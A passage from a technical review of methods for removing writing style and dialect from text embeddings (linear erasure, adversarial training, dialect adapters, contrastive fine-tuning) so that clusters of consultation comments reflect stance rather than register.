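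They also tested whether an eraser fitted to one collection damages embeddings of unrelated texts. They fitted one eraser to bills and news and another to LexisNexis and Wikipedia, then applied both to MiniLM and an English version of E5-base on 16 outside tests of search and text similarity. All but one of the scores changed by 0.01 or less, and the exception was an improvement. By contrast, removing the first principal component nearly destroyed performance on the five legal search tasks. For example, MiniLM's score on a task about consumer contracts fell from 0.656 to 0.018 or 0.029, depending on the collection that supplied the component. That drop is surprisingly large for removing one direction out of 384, particularly since Kiepura and colleagues later found that broad changes to the embeddings only slightly reduced performance on legal search.

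The outside tests suggest that erasure does little general damage, but it could still cause damage within the collection itself. In their theoretical argument, Fan and colleagues treat an embedding as a sum of contributions from content, source, unmeasured factors and noise, and assume that these are uncorrelated. Under this assumption, erasure deletes the part of each similarity that comes from the source. They caution that projection can also change the content part if content and source are related, and that it leaves the unmeasured factors in place.

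Erasure failed to improve retrieval for English news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a handful of articles each. LEACE removes up to one direction fewer than the number of labels, so dozens of sources can mean dozens of directions, and averaging five articles gives a poor estimate of what a source's articles have in common. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar sources, for instance into local and national newspapers. A consultation team that used 40 neighbourhoods as style labels would face the same problem and could likewise merge similar neighbourhoods. Fan and colleagues also mention that an earlier study had mixed results when it used LEACE to remove language information from embeddings for multilingual search, possibly because short queries and long documents don't correspond as closely as two summaries of the same case.

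### From document source to writing style

None of these experiments erased formality or dialect. The retrieval tests on US Supreme Court cases came closest, because Wikipedia and LexisNexis describe the same decisions for different readers. All ten models improved on these tests, but the sources differ in more than style. For example, a Wikipedia entry may explain why a case was controversial, while a legal publisher summarises the holding.

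Gains are likely to be smaller in a consultation, for several reasons. Style labels come from human ratings or a model's guesses, so they are less reliable than source labels, which come from metadata and are almost always right. A single comment can also mix formal and casual sentences, whereas every document has one source. Style probably accounts for less of the variation too. If it doesn't dominate the embeddings as language did in the Swiss cases, the correlation of 0.79 suggests that removing it will help less.

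The human categories in Fan and colleagues' clustering test were also policy areas such as education. Grouping a bill about schools with an article about schools is easier than separating supporters of a bus lane from its opponents. Erasure might group comments about the bus lane together regardless of register and still leave both sides in the same cluster.

Removing style could, however, have more effect on consultation comments, because many are short and style may make up a larger share of what distinguishes them. When Fan and colleagues compared summaries of legal cases from Wikipedia and LexisNexis, the summaries that changed most after erasure were generally short and lacked distinctive facts. Long summaries with factual detail and quotations changed least. But they looked informally at only a few examples, and a large change isn't always an improvement.

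Linear erasure would probably reduce the influence of a consistent style difference on clusters, because the algebra is the same whatever the label means. The size of any improvement is unknown, and a team would have to measure it with its own matched pairs.

### Can clustering use what remains?

Neural networks could still identify gender bias in word vectors after INLP and, in Kiepura and colleagues' experiments, the language of Swiss court decisions after LEACE. But traces that a neural network can detect may not affect k-means.

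There is a simple mathematical reason for optimism. If a share p of comments is formal, dividing the whole collection into formal and informal comments lowers the average k-means error by

p(1 − p)‖μ_F − μ_I‖²

Once the styles have equal average embeddings, dividing the texts exactly by style no longer reduces the error. Dividing them by stance still does if supporters and opponents have different averages.

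The word-vector experiment is consistent with this. Ravfogel and colleagues ran k-means with two clusters on the most male-biased and most female-biased words and measured how closely the clusters matched gender. The match fell from 100% before INLP to 0.31% afterwards.

The nearest neighbours of words changed much less. For each profession on a list, the researchers calculated what share of its 100 nearest words had originally been gender-biased. The correlation between this share and the profession's own original bias was 0.852 before INLP and 0.734 afterwards. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.745, after mean projection. Some of this correlation reflects meaning rather than residual gender, since "chemist" should stay close to other scientific words, many of which originally had a male bias. Still, a clustering method that depends on small neighbourhoods, such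 as HDBSCAN, could be more sensitive to the remaining traces of gender than k-means with two clusters.

K-means can still pick up style if formal and informal comments have the same average but different spreads. Suppose all formal comments score 0 on some coordinate, while half of the informal comments score 3 and the other half −3. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. With three clusters, k-means will put the formal comments in one and split the informal comments between the other two if the comments vary less in other respects. Something like this could happen in practice, because official prose tends to follow a few conventions while informal writing can depart from them in many ways.

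Rescaling the embeddings after erasure can make style linearly detectable again. Erasure changes the lengths of the vectors, so an analyst may rescale them all to length 1, and cosine similarity does this implicitly. Suppose half of the erased formal comments are at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1), while all the informal comments are at (1, 0). Both groups have an average of (1, 0), so they are linearly guarded. Dividing each vector by its length moves the formal comments to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) but leaves the informal ones where they were. The difference in spread has become a difference in averages, and a linear classifier can now separate the groups perfectly using the first coordinate.

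Refitting the eraser after rescaling would make the averages equal again, but the vectors would no longer have length 1. Clustering by straight-line distance without rescaling avoids this conflict.

UMAP is also nonlinear, so equal averages in its input don't guarantee equal averages in its output. It builds its map from each comment's nearest neighbours, and the word vectors retained most of their gender bias in their neighbourhoods. An analyst could apply LEACE to the finished map instead, but a map like Communalytic's has only three dimensions, and removing one could also remove much of the substance.

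A team should therefore audit the coordinates that the clustering algorithm receives, rather than the embeddings immediately after erasure.

### Matching whole distributions

If equal averages aren't enough, the analyst can try to make the full distributions of formal and informal comments match. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) does this with a method called LEOPARD, which searches for an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions and makes the two groups as hard to tell apart as possible within them.

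To compare the groups, the method needs a measure of how close two comments are:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The gap between the two groups is then

average k between formal comments + average k between informal comments − 2 × average k between a formal and an informal comment

If the groups have the same distribution, formal and informal comments are on average as close to each other as to comments in their own group, and the gap is zero. Any difference in distribution makes the gap positive. In the example with formal comments at 0 and informal ones at 3 and −3, the averages match but the gap is positive, so the method would tend to remove that coordinate. The measure doesn't enforce exactly equal averages, so one version of the method applies a form of LEACE first.

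Saillenfest and Lemberger report that LEOPARD outperformed earlier nonlinear methods on many standard tests. One of their datasets has 176,000 tweets labeled as African American or Standard American English, so the paper is more relevant to dialect than most work on erasure. They tested how well the method hides an attribute and whether it makes classifiers fairer, but they did not examine clusters of opinions.

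Matching distributions suits clustering better than matching averages. If formal and informal comments had the same distribution, even a method that relies on local density, such as HDBSCAN, would have no general tendency to separate them. However, matching distributions usually removes more dimensions. LEACE removes one direction for a two-way label, while LEOPARD removes as many as the analyst allows. Keeping fewer dimensions hides style better but discards more of the other information. Saillenfest and Lemberger say no number of dimensions is best in every case. A consultation team would have to try several and stop when supporters and opponents of the bus lane started to become harder to tell apart.

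## Adversarial removal of style during training

Adversarial training changes the embedding model itself so that a classifier can no longer detect style in its embeddings, whereas linear projection edits embeddings after the model has produced them. The classifier can be nonlinear, so the method could in principle remove traces of style that LEACE leaves behind. But training also needs something to stop the model from discarding the substance of the text. Most experiments have used a labelled task for this, and clustering has no such task.

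### The joint loss

An encoder h turns a text x into an embedding h(x). A task classifier c uses the embedding to predict a label y that the encoder should preserve, such as whether a comment supports a bus lane. The adversary, adv, is another classifier, and it predicts the style label z from the same embedding. Training adjusts the adversary to lower its own loss,

L(adv(h(x)), z)

and adjusts the encoder and task classifier to lower

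L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

where L penalises wrong predictions and λ sets the weight of style removal. Because of the minus sign, the second quantity falls when the adversary's predictions get worse.

Standard training software lowers one loss for the whole network, but here the encoder has to raise a loss that the adversary lowers. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the embedding unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradients (how the loss would change with each weight) by −λ. They developed the method for images. A network trained on plain handwritten digits recognised 57.5% of digits blended with photographs, and 81.5% when they added gradient reversal.

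### One training step

Suppose an embedding is a single number,

e = α × stance + β × style

where stance is 1 for supporters of the bus lane and −1 for opponents, and style is 1 for formal comments and −1 for informal ones. The encoder's weights, α and β, both start at 0.5. The task classifier predicts stance as w × e, the adversary predicts style as v × e, and both losses are squared errors. With one comment of each of the four kinds, the average losses are

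task loss = (wα − 1)² + (wβ)²

adversary loss = (vα)² + (vβ − 1)²

The best values of w and v are both 1 at this point, so if the classifiers have already reached them, only the encoder changes. The gradient of the task loss is −1 for α and 1 for β. The adversary's is the opposite, 1 for α and −1 for β. Training moves each weight against its total gradient, here multiplied by a learning rate of 0.1:

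| Treatment of the adversary's gradient | New α | New β | Share of variance due to stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added without reversal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Ignored (λ = 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Reversed (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 84% |

Reversal makes the two gradients add up. Otherwise they would cancel, and the encoder would keep as much style as before. In the next step, the adversary adjusts v to the new embeddings, and the process repeats.

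The layer scales only the gradient that reaches the encoder, so the adversary learns at full speed whatever the value of λ. Early in training, though, the adversary's gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ gradually, using

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the share of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

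### The task decides which substance survives

If an encoder gives every text the same embedding, any adversary can only make the same guess for every text, and so can the task classifier. The task loss is the only term in the formula that penalises the classifier's failure.

The task classifier protects only the information its task requires. If the task is to predict stance, an encoder could put every supporter at one point and every opponent at another. The task classifier would then be perfect and, if style and stance are unrelated, the adversary would do no better than chance. But a supporter who wants faster journeys would have the same embedding as one who wants cleaner air, so no clustering algorithm could separate them.

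### The first test on dialect

Elazar and Goldberg tested the method on tweets with race labels from the Blodgett dialect corpus. They trained one encoder to predict sentiment, using labels derived from emojis that they then deleted from the tweets. They trained a second to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, after deleting the user names. Each encoder was a small recurrent network, which reads text word by word, and was trained on about 166,000 tweets. Both labels were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

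A network trained directly to predict race was right 83.9% of the time. To measure how much information about race the task encoders contained, the researchers froze them and trained a probe, called the attacker. It predicted race with 64.5% accuracy from the sentiment encoder and 71.5% from the mention encoder, although neither task involved race.

They then repeated the training with an adversary. Its accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which suggested that race could no longer be detected from the sentiment encoder's output. But an attacker with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets, still reached 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets the encoder had never seen, the attacker reached 59.7%. Race remained more detectable in the mention encoder, at 63.1%.

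An adversary can do badly because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary is learning. An attacker trained on the fixed embeddings can then find style information that remains. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives a further, theoretical reason to distrust the adversary's score. If the unwanted label correlates with the task label among hard cases, an encoder that keeps the unwanted feature can achieve a lower joint loss than one that drops it, with the same adversary accuracy.

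Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap with adversaries that had more hidden units, more weight or several copies with different starting points:

| Adversary during training | Sentiment accuracy | Race accuracy of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| One, 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| One, 8,000 hidden units | 65.0% | 57.1% |
| One, λ = 3 | 65.8% | 60.2% |
| One, λ = 5 | 50.0% | Not reported |
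| Two | 62.4% | 57.4% |
| Five | 63.8% | 54.8% |

Using five adversaries hid race best, but with ten the model could not learn the sentiment task. Increasing λ did not help either, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than chance. Larger networks and larger values of λ did help in some tests on age and gender, but no setting was best in every test.

The remaining traces of race came partly from rare words, probably because training had seldom adjusted their embeddings. Tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets they classified correctly only half the time. Rare words are therefore a concern for consultations, where a dialect word may appear only a few times.

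However, an attacker accuracy of 56% indicates only a weak signal, which may have little effect on k-means. With the standard adversary, sentiment accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, while mention accuracy barely changed, from 81.2% to 81.5%. The overall loss of substance is harder to judge because the study didn't test whether the encoders kept information their tasks didn't need, such as the topic of a tweet.

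### How far the leakage generalises

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues asked whether the attackers had learned general signs of a demographic group or quirks of one dataset. They reran only the mention task, with gender and age as the attributes to hide, and did not retest race or dialect.

After adversarial training, the attackers still identified gender and age with 53.7% and 53.5% accuracy on held-out tweets from the original dataset. On other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, their accuracy was between 48% and 53%, except for age in blogs, where it was 55.1%. Attackers trained on an encoder trained without an adversary did hardly better on these collections, at 50% to 52%, so there had been little general information about gender or age to remove.

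Barrett and colleagues concluded that researchers should test for leakage on new samples and other kinds of text. They described this as separate from the finding that adversarial training can fail to remove an attribute. The 59.7% result for race came from new tweets in the same corpus, so it is unclear how well that attacker would do on text from outside it. Predictions of race may well generalise better than predictions of gender or age, because the race labels depend directly on the language of the tweets.

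A consultation team clusters only one sample, so it has less reason to dismiss that sample's quirks. If older respondents all copied a phrase from the same leaflet, that phrase could cause their comments to cluster together even though it doesn't predict age in other texts.

### Replacing the task label

A consultation team could label some comments by stance and train the encoder to predict those labels, but this would protect only information about stance from removal. To protect other information, the team needs a substitute for the labels. The encoder can then be a small network that takes finished embeddings as input, which also suits teams that can't retrain the embedding model.

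The simplest substitute is a penalty for moving away from the original embedding:

average ‖h(x) − x‖²

where x is now the original embedding. This protects each feature in proportion to how much it makes the embeddings vary. Deleting a stance difference that accounts for 2% of the variation would incur only 2% of the penalty for giving every comment the average embedding. With a linear encoder and complete removal of what a linear adversary could use, this is the problem that LEACE solves exactly, so adversarial training is only worth the trouble against nonlinear traces.

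Another option is reconstruction, in which a decoder d has to rebuild the original embedding from the new one and the style label:

average ‖x − d(h(x), z)‖²

The decoder receives the style label separately, so the encoder can drop style without making reconstruction worse. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that if reconstruction is perfect and the new embedding is statistically independent of the erased attribute, the new embedding retains all the other information in the original. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. The paper enforces independence with a statistical penalty instead of an adversary, but the decoder could serve the same purpose in adversarial training.

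Reconstruction is a weak safeguard for clustering because it preserves the information in the embeddings but not the distances between them. A decoder can undo any reversible distortion, so two comments that were close together could end up far apart without increasing the loss.

A similarity loss penalises changes in the cosine similarity between pairs of comments. If it covers every pair, it also preserves the similarity that comes from shared style. The team could restrict it to pairs with the same style label, which would preserve the clusters among formal comments and among informal ones. But the loss then wouldn't constrain how similar formal comments are to informal ones.

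Suppose half the writers in each style support the bus lane. An encoder could put formal supporters with informal opponents, and formal opponents with informal supporters. The adversary would then predict style no better than chance, and distances between comments in the same style would not change. Reconstruction could also be perfect, since a decoder given the style can reverse the swap. Simai and colleagues rule out such swaps with an extra assumption, which fails when supporters and opponents are equally common. Training that starts from the original embeddings may not produce so severe an error, but an adversary only compares groups, while matched pairs identify which formal comment corresponds to which informal one.

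Experiments suggest that erasure without task labels loses more of the information the task needs. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erased race from embeddings of the same kind of dialect tweets. The loss of sentiment or mention accuracy was minimal with task labels and more noticeable without them. The labels made less difference in another dataset, where the task was to distinguish 28 occupations. Akbari and colleagues suggest that a two-way distinction contributes a weaker signal to the embedding, so a general substitute for task labels is less likely to preserve it. Support for a bus lane is also a two-way distinction, so it may be similarly hard to preserve without labels.

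### Dialect adapters

In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) combined an adversary with matched sentence pairs. They added adapters (small trainable layers) to the language model RoBERTa and kept the model's own weights fixed. To make the training pairs, they used the rule-based tool Multi-VALUE to create a dialect version of each of 1,000 standard English sentences.

One part of the loss is the distance between the original model's embedding of a standard sentence and the adapted model's embedding of its dialect version. The standard embedding stays fixed, so the adapters can't reduce this distance by giving every text the same embedding. The sentence pairs don't show which words correspond, so the other part of the loss comes from an adversary that compares dialect and standard sentences at the word level.

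The researchers tested the adapters on seven language tasks that Multi-VALUE had translated into dialect. For African American English, the average score rose from 74.7 to 77.5, compared with 83.5 for standard English, so the adapters closed about a third of the gap. The gain was 3.9 points for Singaporean English but only 0.3 for Indian English and 0.4 for Nigerian English.

More than three-quarters of the gain for African American English came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. The score for rating how similar two sentences are, the task closest to clustering, rose from 88.7 to 89.6. Sentiment accuracy fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

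Nearly all the benefit came from the matched pairs. When Held and colleagues removed only the adversary, the average dropped by just 0.3 points. When they removed only the alignment loss, it fell to 32.6, and sentiment accuracy was close to chance. They attribute this to unstable training and mode collapse, in which a network produces nearly the same output for different inputs.

A follow-up, *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023), replaced the adversary with a direct measure of the distance between the dialect and standard distributions, and reported similar performance. Both methods were trained on dialect text generated by rules. Held and colleagues say they are unsure how well their adapters would handle the changes of topic and register that often accompany real dialect.

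### Tests on newer encoders

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested gradient reversal on dialect or formality in a modern text encoder. Researchers still use adversarial training for other attributes. *UniBERT* (2025) uses it to make a text encoder's representations similar across languages, and *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) uses gradient reversal to hide which model generated an audio clip.

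Recent work on dialect mostly uses methods other than adversarial training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) shifts a language model's internal states along a dialect direction without any training. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, trained a classifier to detect dialect and used it to give less weight to tweets whose dialect was easy to predict. With the language model BERT, this cut a measure of the gap in sentiment classification performance between dialect groups from 0.267 to 0.124, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.2%. They describe adversarial training as difficult to stabilise.

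The closest recent test of an adversary is by Akbari and colleagues, who experimented on BERT, a model from 2018. They compared their method with several earlier ones, including Adversarial Scrubbing, which fine-tunes a model against an adversary. Even the best of the earlier methods left race 12 to 13 percentage points more predictable than chance in the dialect tweets. Their method, which penalises statistical dependence directly, reduced the predictability of race to close to chance. At a given level of fairness, it also preserved more sentiment accuracy with embeddings from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than with BERT's, so dialect may be easier to separate from sentiment in newer models.

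## Contrastive fine-tuning on rewrites that change only the style

The dialect adapter TADA got nearly all of its benefit from matched pairs rather than from its adversary. Contrastive fine-tuning also uses matched pairs but has no adversary. Researchers have tested it on opinions and on clusters of opinions, but their rewrites changed wording in general rather than dialect or register specifically.

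### Anchor, positive and negative

Each training example starts with an anchor, for instance a resident's comment. The positive is a text that should end up close to the anchor, and the negatives are texts that should end up further away. For an anchor a and positive p, fine-tuning lowers the same loss that developers use to train embedding models in the first place:

−log [ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, d)/τ) ]

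Here, s is cosine similarity, and the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. Only the choice of texts is new. To remove style, the positive should be a text with the anchor's claim in another register or dialect, and the hard negative should be a text with the opposite claim in the anchor's register. Other texts in the batch serve as easy negatives.

The temperature, τ, determines how much the closest negatives dominate the sum. Suppose the opposite claim has a similarity of 0.7 to the anchor and an unrelated comment has a similarity of 0.2. The opposite claim then contributes about 22,000 times as much as the unrelated comment at a temperature of 0.05, but only 1.6 times as much at a temperature of 1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the texts that the model is most likely to confuse with the positive.

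### A triplet about the bus lane

The following invented embeddings have coordinates for topic, stance and style:

| Role | Comment | Topic | Stance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | "The lane would shorten journeys and merits approval." | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Positive | "yes build it, we'd all get there quicker" | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Hard negative | "The lane would lengthen journeys and should be refused." | 2 | −1 | 2 |
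| Easy negative | "Sunday opening would help library users and merits approval." | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Easy negative | "Sunday opening would overstretch library staff and should be refused." | −2 | −1 | 2 |

At the start, the anchor has a similarity of 0.78 to the opposite claim and 0.11 to the positive. Suppose fine-tuning can rescale each coordinate. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is:

| Change to the embeddings | Loss without the hard negative | Loss with the hard negative |
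|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.86 |
| Remove style | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Remove style and stance | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Remove style and double stance | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Removing style lowers the loss a great deal in both columns. But without the hard negative, the loss is lowest when the model removes stance too. Topic is enough to tell the positive from the library comments, and keeping stance only makes the anchor more similar to the comment from the library's supporter. The resulting clusters would ignore register but mix supporters of the lane with opponents. With the hard negative, the loss rises if the model removes stance and falls if it strengthens stance.

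At a temperature of 0.05, the easy negatives would contribute little to the loss once style was gone from the embeddings. Training without the hard negative would then do nothing to preserve stance, but would not actively remove it.

Easy negatives cause a different problem if every comment in the batch is about the bus lane. Many of them will support it, and the loss will push them away from the anchor even though their writers agree. A simpler loss avoids this by comparing the positive with only its own hard negative, n:

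log [ 1 + exp((s(a, n) − s(a, p))/τ) ]

### Focus On Facts

Adeola tried this kind of training on facts instead of opinions, using Wikipedia passages, scientific abstracts, short stories and reasoning exercises. For each text, a language model wrote a rewrite that was meant to keep every fact, and a near-copy with one fact altered. For example, one near-copy changed the magnesium surface in a physics abstract to a beryllium surface. This produced 83,263 triplets, of which Adeola used 66,610 to fine-tune an embedding model with 80 million parameters and 8,327 to test it. Training used a temperature of 0.05 and extra negatives from each batch.

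| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of original and rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Average similarity of original and altered near-copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Cases where the rewrite was closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| Average similarity across styles, on other texts | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Retrieval of versions of the same source text | 98.84% | 88.36% |
| Similarity gap between entailment and contradiction | 0.224 | 0.085 |

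Before training, the near-copy with the wrong fact scored higher than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. Training shifted the comparison toward the rewrite in 98.5% of cases, but the rewrite scored higher in only 29.37%. Averaged over all cases, the rewrite scored 0.033 higher, so its lead in the cases where it scored higher must have averaged at least 0.11. The model apparently learned to recognise some alterations clearly but gave too little weight to most.

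The cross-style result, which comes from DiSC, a separate collection of texts rewritten in several styles, is less impressive than it looks because training raised similarities almost everywhere. For example, the average similarity of sentence pairs that neither support nor contradict each other rose from 0.43 to 0.86. The silhouette score is more informative about clustering because it compares distances within groups to distances between them. It rose only from 0.68 to 0.71 when the versions of each source text were treated as a group. Retrieval became worse, meaning that a text's nearest neighbours were less often other versions of the same text.

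The entailment result matters more for a consultation. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Supporters and opponents of a bus lane often contradict each other, for example about whether it would speed up journeys, and clustering can separate them only if the embeddings reflect the contradiction.

The fall from 0.224 to 0.085 exaggerates the damage, though, since k-means produces the same clusters when all distances shrink in proportion. If the embeddings have length 1, the average squared distance between contradictory pairs was 1.47 times that between entailing pairs before training, and 1.76 times afterwards. But these averages don't show how much the two kinds of pair overlap. A classifier based on decision trees, which are not sensitive to scale, distinguished entailment from contradiction with 83.8% accuracy before training and 70.6% afterwards.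 Training had therefore removed information about contradiction, or at least made it harder to use.

One likely reason is that the faithful rewrites kept every detail, so the model learned to treat an omission as a change of fact. Entailed sentences and summaries often leave details out. The similarity between one summary and its article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, even though human judges considered the two fully consistent. In a consultation, "just build it" could end up far from a long letter in favour of the lane. If informal comments are usually shorter, this would partly restore the split that the training was meant to remove.

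The fine-tuned model may also score texts as similar because they share names, even when their claims differ. It gave a similarity of 0.89 to a summary that combined the right people and places with false claims, compared with 0.41 for the original model. Nearly every comment about a bus lane mentions the same street, so comments for and against the lane could end up in the same cluster.

The rewrites averaged 574 words, about five times as long as the originals and the near-copies, so the model could have learned to recognise long-winded machine prose as well as matching facts. After training, Adeola found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the winning margin and how much a rewrite expanded the text, which makes a simple preference for length unlikely. This result can't rule out a preference for the rewrites' general style, because the near-copies never had that style. The experiment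 also didn't include human checks of whether the rewrites kept the facts.

### Pushing opposite opinions apart

Embeddings trained to separate opposing views are known as stance-aware embeddings. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, trained them on debates from Kialo, a website where users attach arguments for and against to a claim. The claim is the anchor, an argument for it is the positive, and an argument against it is the negative. One of their two losses is

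max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m)

where D is distance and m is a margin. Once the opposing argument is further from the claim than the supporting one by at least m, the loss is zero and training leaves the triplet alone.

Before training, the model all-mpnet-base-v2 gave agreeing and opposing pairs almost the same distribution of similarities. The divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.004. Adding small layers and training them raised the divergence to 0.44, while the model's correlation with human ratings of general similarity fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Retraining the whole model with the same margin raised the divergence to 0.71 but reduced the correlation to 0.63.

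Ghafouri and colleagues also searched tweets by members of the US Congress for "Abortion is healthcare". Democrats had written 76% of the results from the original model and 91% of those from the fine-tuned one. For "Abortion is murder", the share from Republicans rose from 67% to 80%, but the 80% is only 12 tweets out of 15.

This training does not specifically target style, because the arguments for and against a claim come from different people and differ in many ways. It also treats two arguments for the same claim as agreeing even if they give different reasons, so the embeddings could capture stance more clearly but lose some of the arguments' substance.

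*Topic-Guided Sampling For Data-Efficient Multi-Domain Stance Detection* (2023) reports that contrastive training for stance detection raised the purity of k-means clusters of 200 unseen texts from 0.312 to 0.776. The clustering used embeddings reduced with t-SNE, which, like UMAP, preserves neighbourhoods better than large distances. The result shows that contrastive training can reshape clusters, but the experiment did not vary style while holding the claim fixed.

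### Rewording one opinion and reversing another

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* uses training triplets that come closest to the bus lane triplet. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote opinions on political issues, and GPT-4o rewrote each one twice, once keeping the stance but changing the wording, and once reversing the stance but keeping most of the wording. The researchers fine-tuned sentence-T5-XL, an embedding model, on only 750 triplets, which took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

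They also explain mathematically why this should work. Split the positive's lead over the negative into a part due to stance, Δ_S, and a part due to everything else, Δ_T:

lead = Δ_S + λΔ_T

Ordinary cosine similarity sets λ to 1. In these triplets, the wrong text is usually closer to the anchor in wording, so Δ_T is negative on average. The researchers prove that if Δ_T is negative on average for any given stance parts, every λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1. The training loss therefore favours reducing the weight on wording.

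Fine-tuning could also reduce the weight on style too far. If similarly worded texts always disagree in the training set, the model can learn to push similarly worded texts apart. The researchers stopped training early for this reason. A consultation team could also include some positives that share the anchor's style and some negatives that don't, since people who agree sometimes write alike.

To find out which half of the triplet matters, the researchers varied how closely each version followed the original wording. They tested the models on 875 new triplets made from real participants' comments and on 11 datasets from online deliberations and surveys. For the 11 datasets, the model had to use a participant's own writing to predict which of two statements that participant preferred.

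| Same-stance version | Opposite-stance version | Correct on new triplets | Correct on real preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No fine-tuning | 48.3% | 65.2% |
| Similar wording | Different wording | 71.1% | 64.3% |
| Different wording | Different wording | 74.1% | 66.0% |
| Similar wording | Similar wording | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| Different wording | Similar wording | 79.9% | 68.5% |

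The closely worded opposite helped more than the reworded match, but using both worked best. Every version included some form of the opposite opinion, so the experiment doesn't test whether removing style could also remove stance, as in the bus lane example.

The improvement on real preferences was much smaller than on the artificial triplets, and it depended on the model. With all-mpnet-base-v2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 27.4% on the triplets and from 57.8% to 58.6% on real preferences. The stance-aware model that Ghafouri and colleagues built from all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 58.5% on real preferences. The choice of embedding model therefore mattered more than the choice between these two kinds of training.

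The researchers also clustered participants in three discussions on Remesh, an online deliberation platform, by the average embedding of their comments. They compared how often people approved of comments from their own cluster and from other clusters. After fine-tuning, the average difference over 12 combinations of topic and number of clusters rose from 5.6 to 6.7 percentage points, with increases in 10 of the 12. This is direct evidence that contrastive fine-tuning can improve clusters of opinions, but the improvement is small and the study didn't measure whether it came from ignoring dialect or formality.

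### Turning style pairs round

Researchers need the same kind of matched pairs to train embeddings that capture style instead of ignoring it. For *STYLEDISTANCE*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) chose 40 style features, including formal tone, contractions and misspelled words, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each. The two sentences in a pair have nearly the same content, but one has the feature and the other lacks it or has less of it. The prompts varied the topic, length, tense and type of sentence to make the pairs more varied.

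To train a style model, Patel and colleagues took the anchor and the positive from different pairs, so that they shared a style but not a topic. The negative was a paraphrase of one of them without that style. For formality, a triplet might contain a formal comment about buses, a formal comment about libraries and an informal version of the bus comment. The model learns to embed the two formal comments close together.

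Swapping the positive and the negative trains the model to group texts by content instead of style, so it learns to place the informal bus comment near the formal one. This works for the half of the triplets in which the negative paraphrases the anchor. In the other half, the negative paraphrases the positive, so a swap would pull together two texts that share neither style nor content. For these triplets, the old positive should become the anchor, its paraphrase the new positive, and the old anchor the new negative. All of the roughly 320,000 triplets would then be usable.

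A consultation team would still have to adapt the training data. The negatives in the reversed triplets are about other topics and don't include opposite claims, so they teach the model to preserve topic but not stance. The 40 style features include positive sentiment and sarcasm but no dialects. A model that learned to ignore sentiment could group praise for the lane with complaints about it.

Unpaired texts in different styles would be easier to use than matched pairs, but Ostheimer, Kloft and Fellenz (2025) had poor results when they used them to learn style in *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings*. A classifier using embeddings from the language model BERT could tell formal from informal sentences with 88.4% accuracy before contrastive training, but only 78.3% to 86.2% afterwards, depending on how they sampled the sentences. They suggest that one possible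 reason is the lack of matched pairs, though the training loss may also have pushed different styles too far apart.

### Do machine rewrites keep the meaning?

All this training assumes that the two texts in a pair make the same claim. Human annotators agreed with 92% of the style labels in a sample of Patel and colleagues' sentences. For content, Patel and colleagues relied on an average similarity of 0.88 from all-mpnet-base-v2. That is weak evidence that both texts take the same stance, because before fine-tuning the same model gave reversed opinions higher similarity scores than reworded ones in over 90% of the triplets in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*.

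A rewrite can also keep the stance but lose part of the claim. In that paper's opening example, the writer demands that something be "legal" and objects to religion in politics, but the reworded version contains only a call for secular legislation. Most readers would put both texts on the same side, but the writer might not accept the rewrite as a full statement of the original, so it would fail the matched-pair test.

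*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested machine rewrites of dialect by having a Gemini model rewrite 17,479 tweets from African American English into Standard American English, then translate them back. An automatic comparison of the originals with the back-translations gave an average score of 0.95 out of 1. A high score can still hide an error that the second translation undoes. For instance, changing "the buses be late" to "the buses are late" loses the information that the delays are regular, but the model could guess the "be" when translating back, and the score would not reflect the loss.

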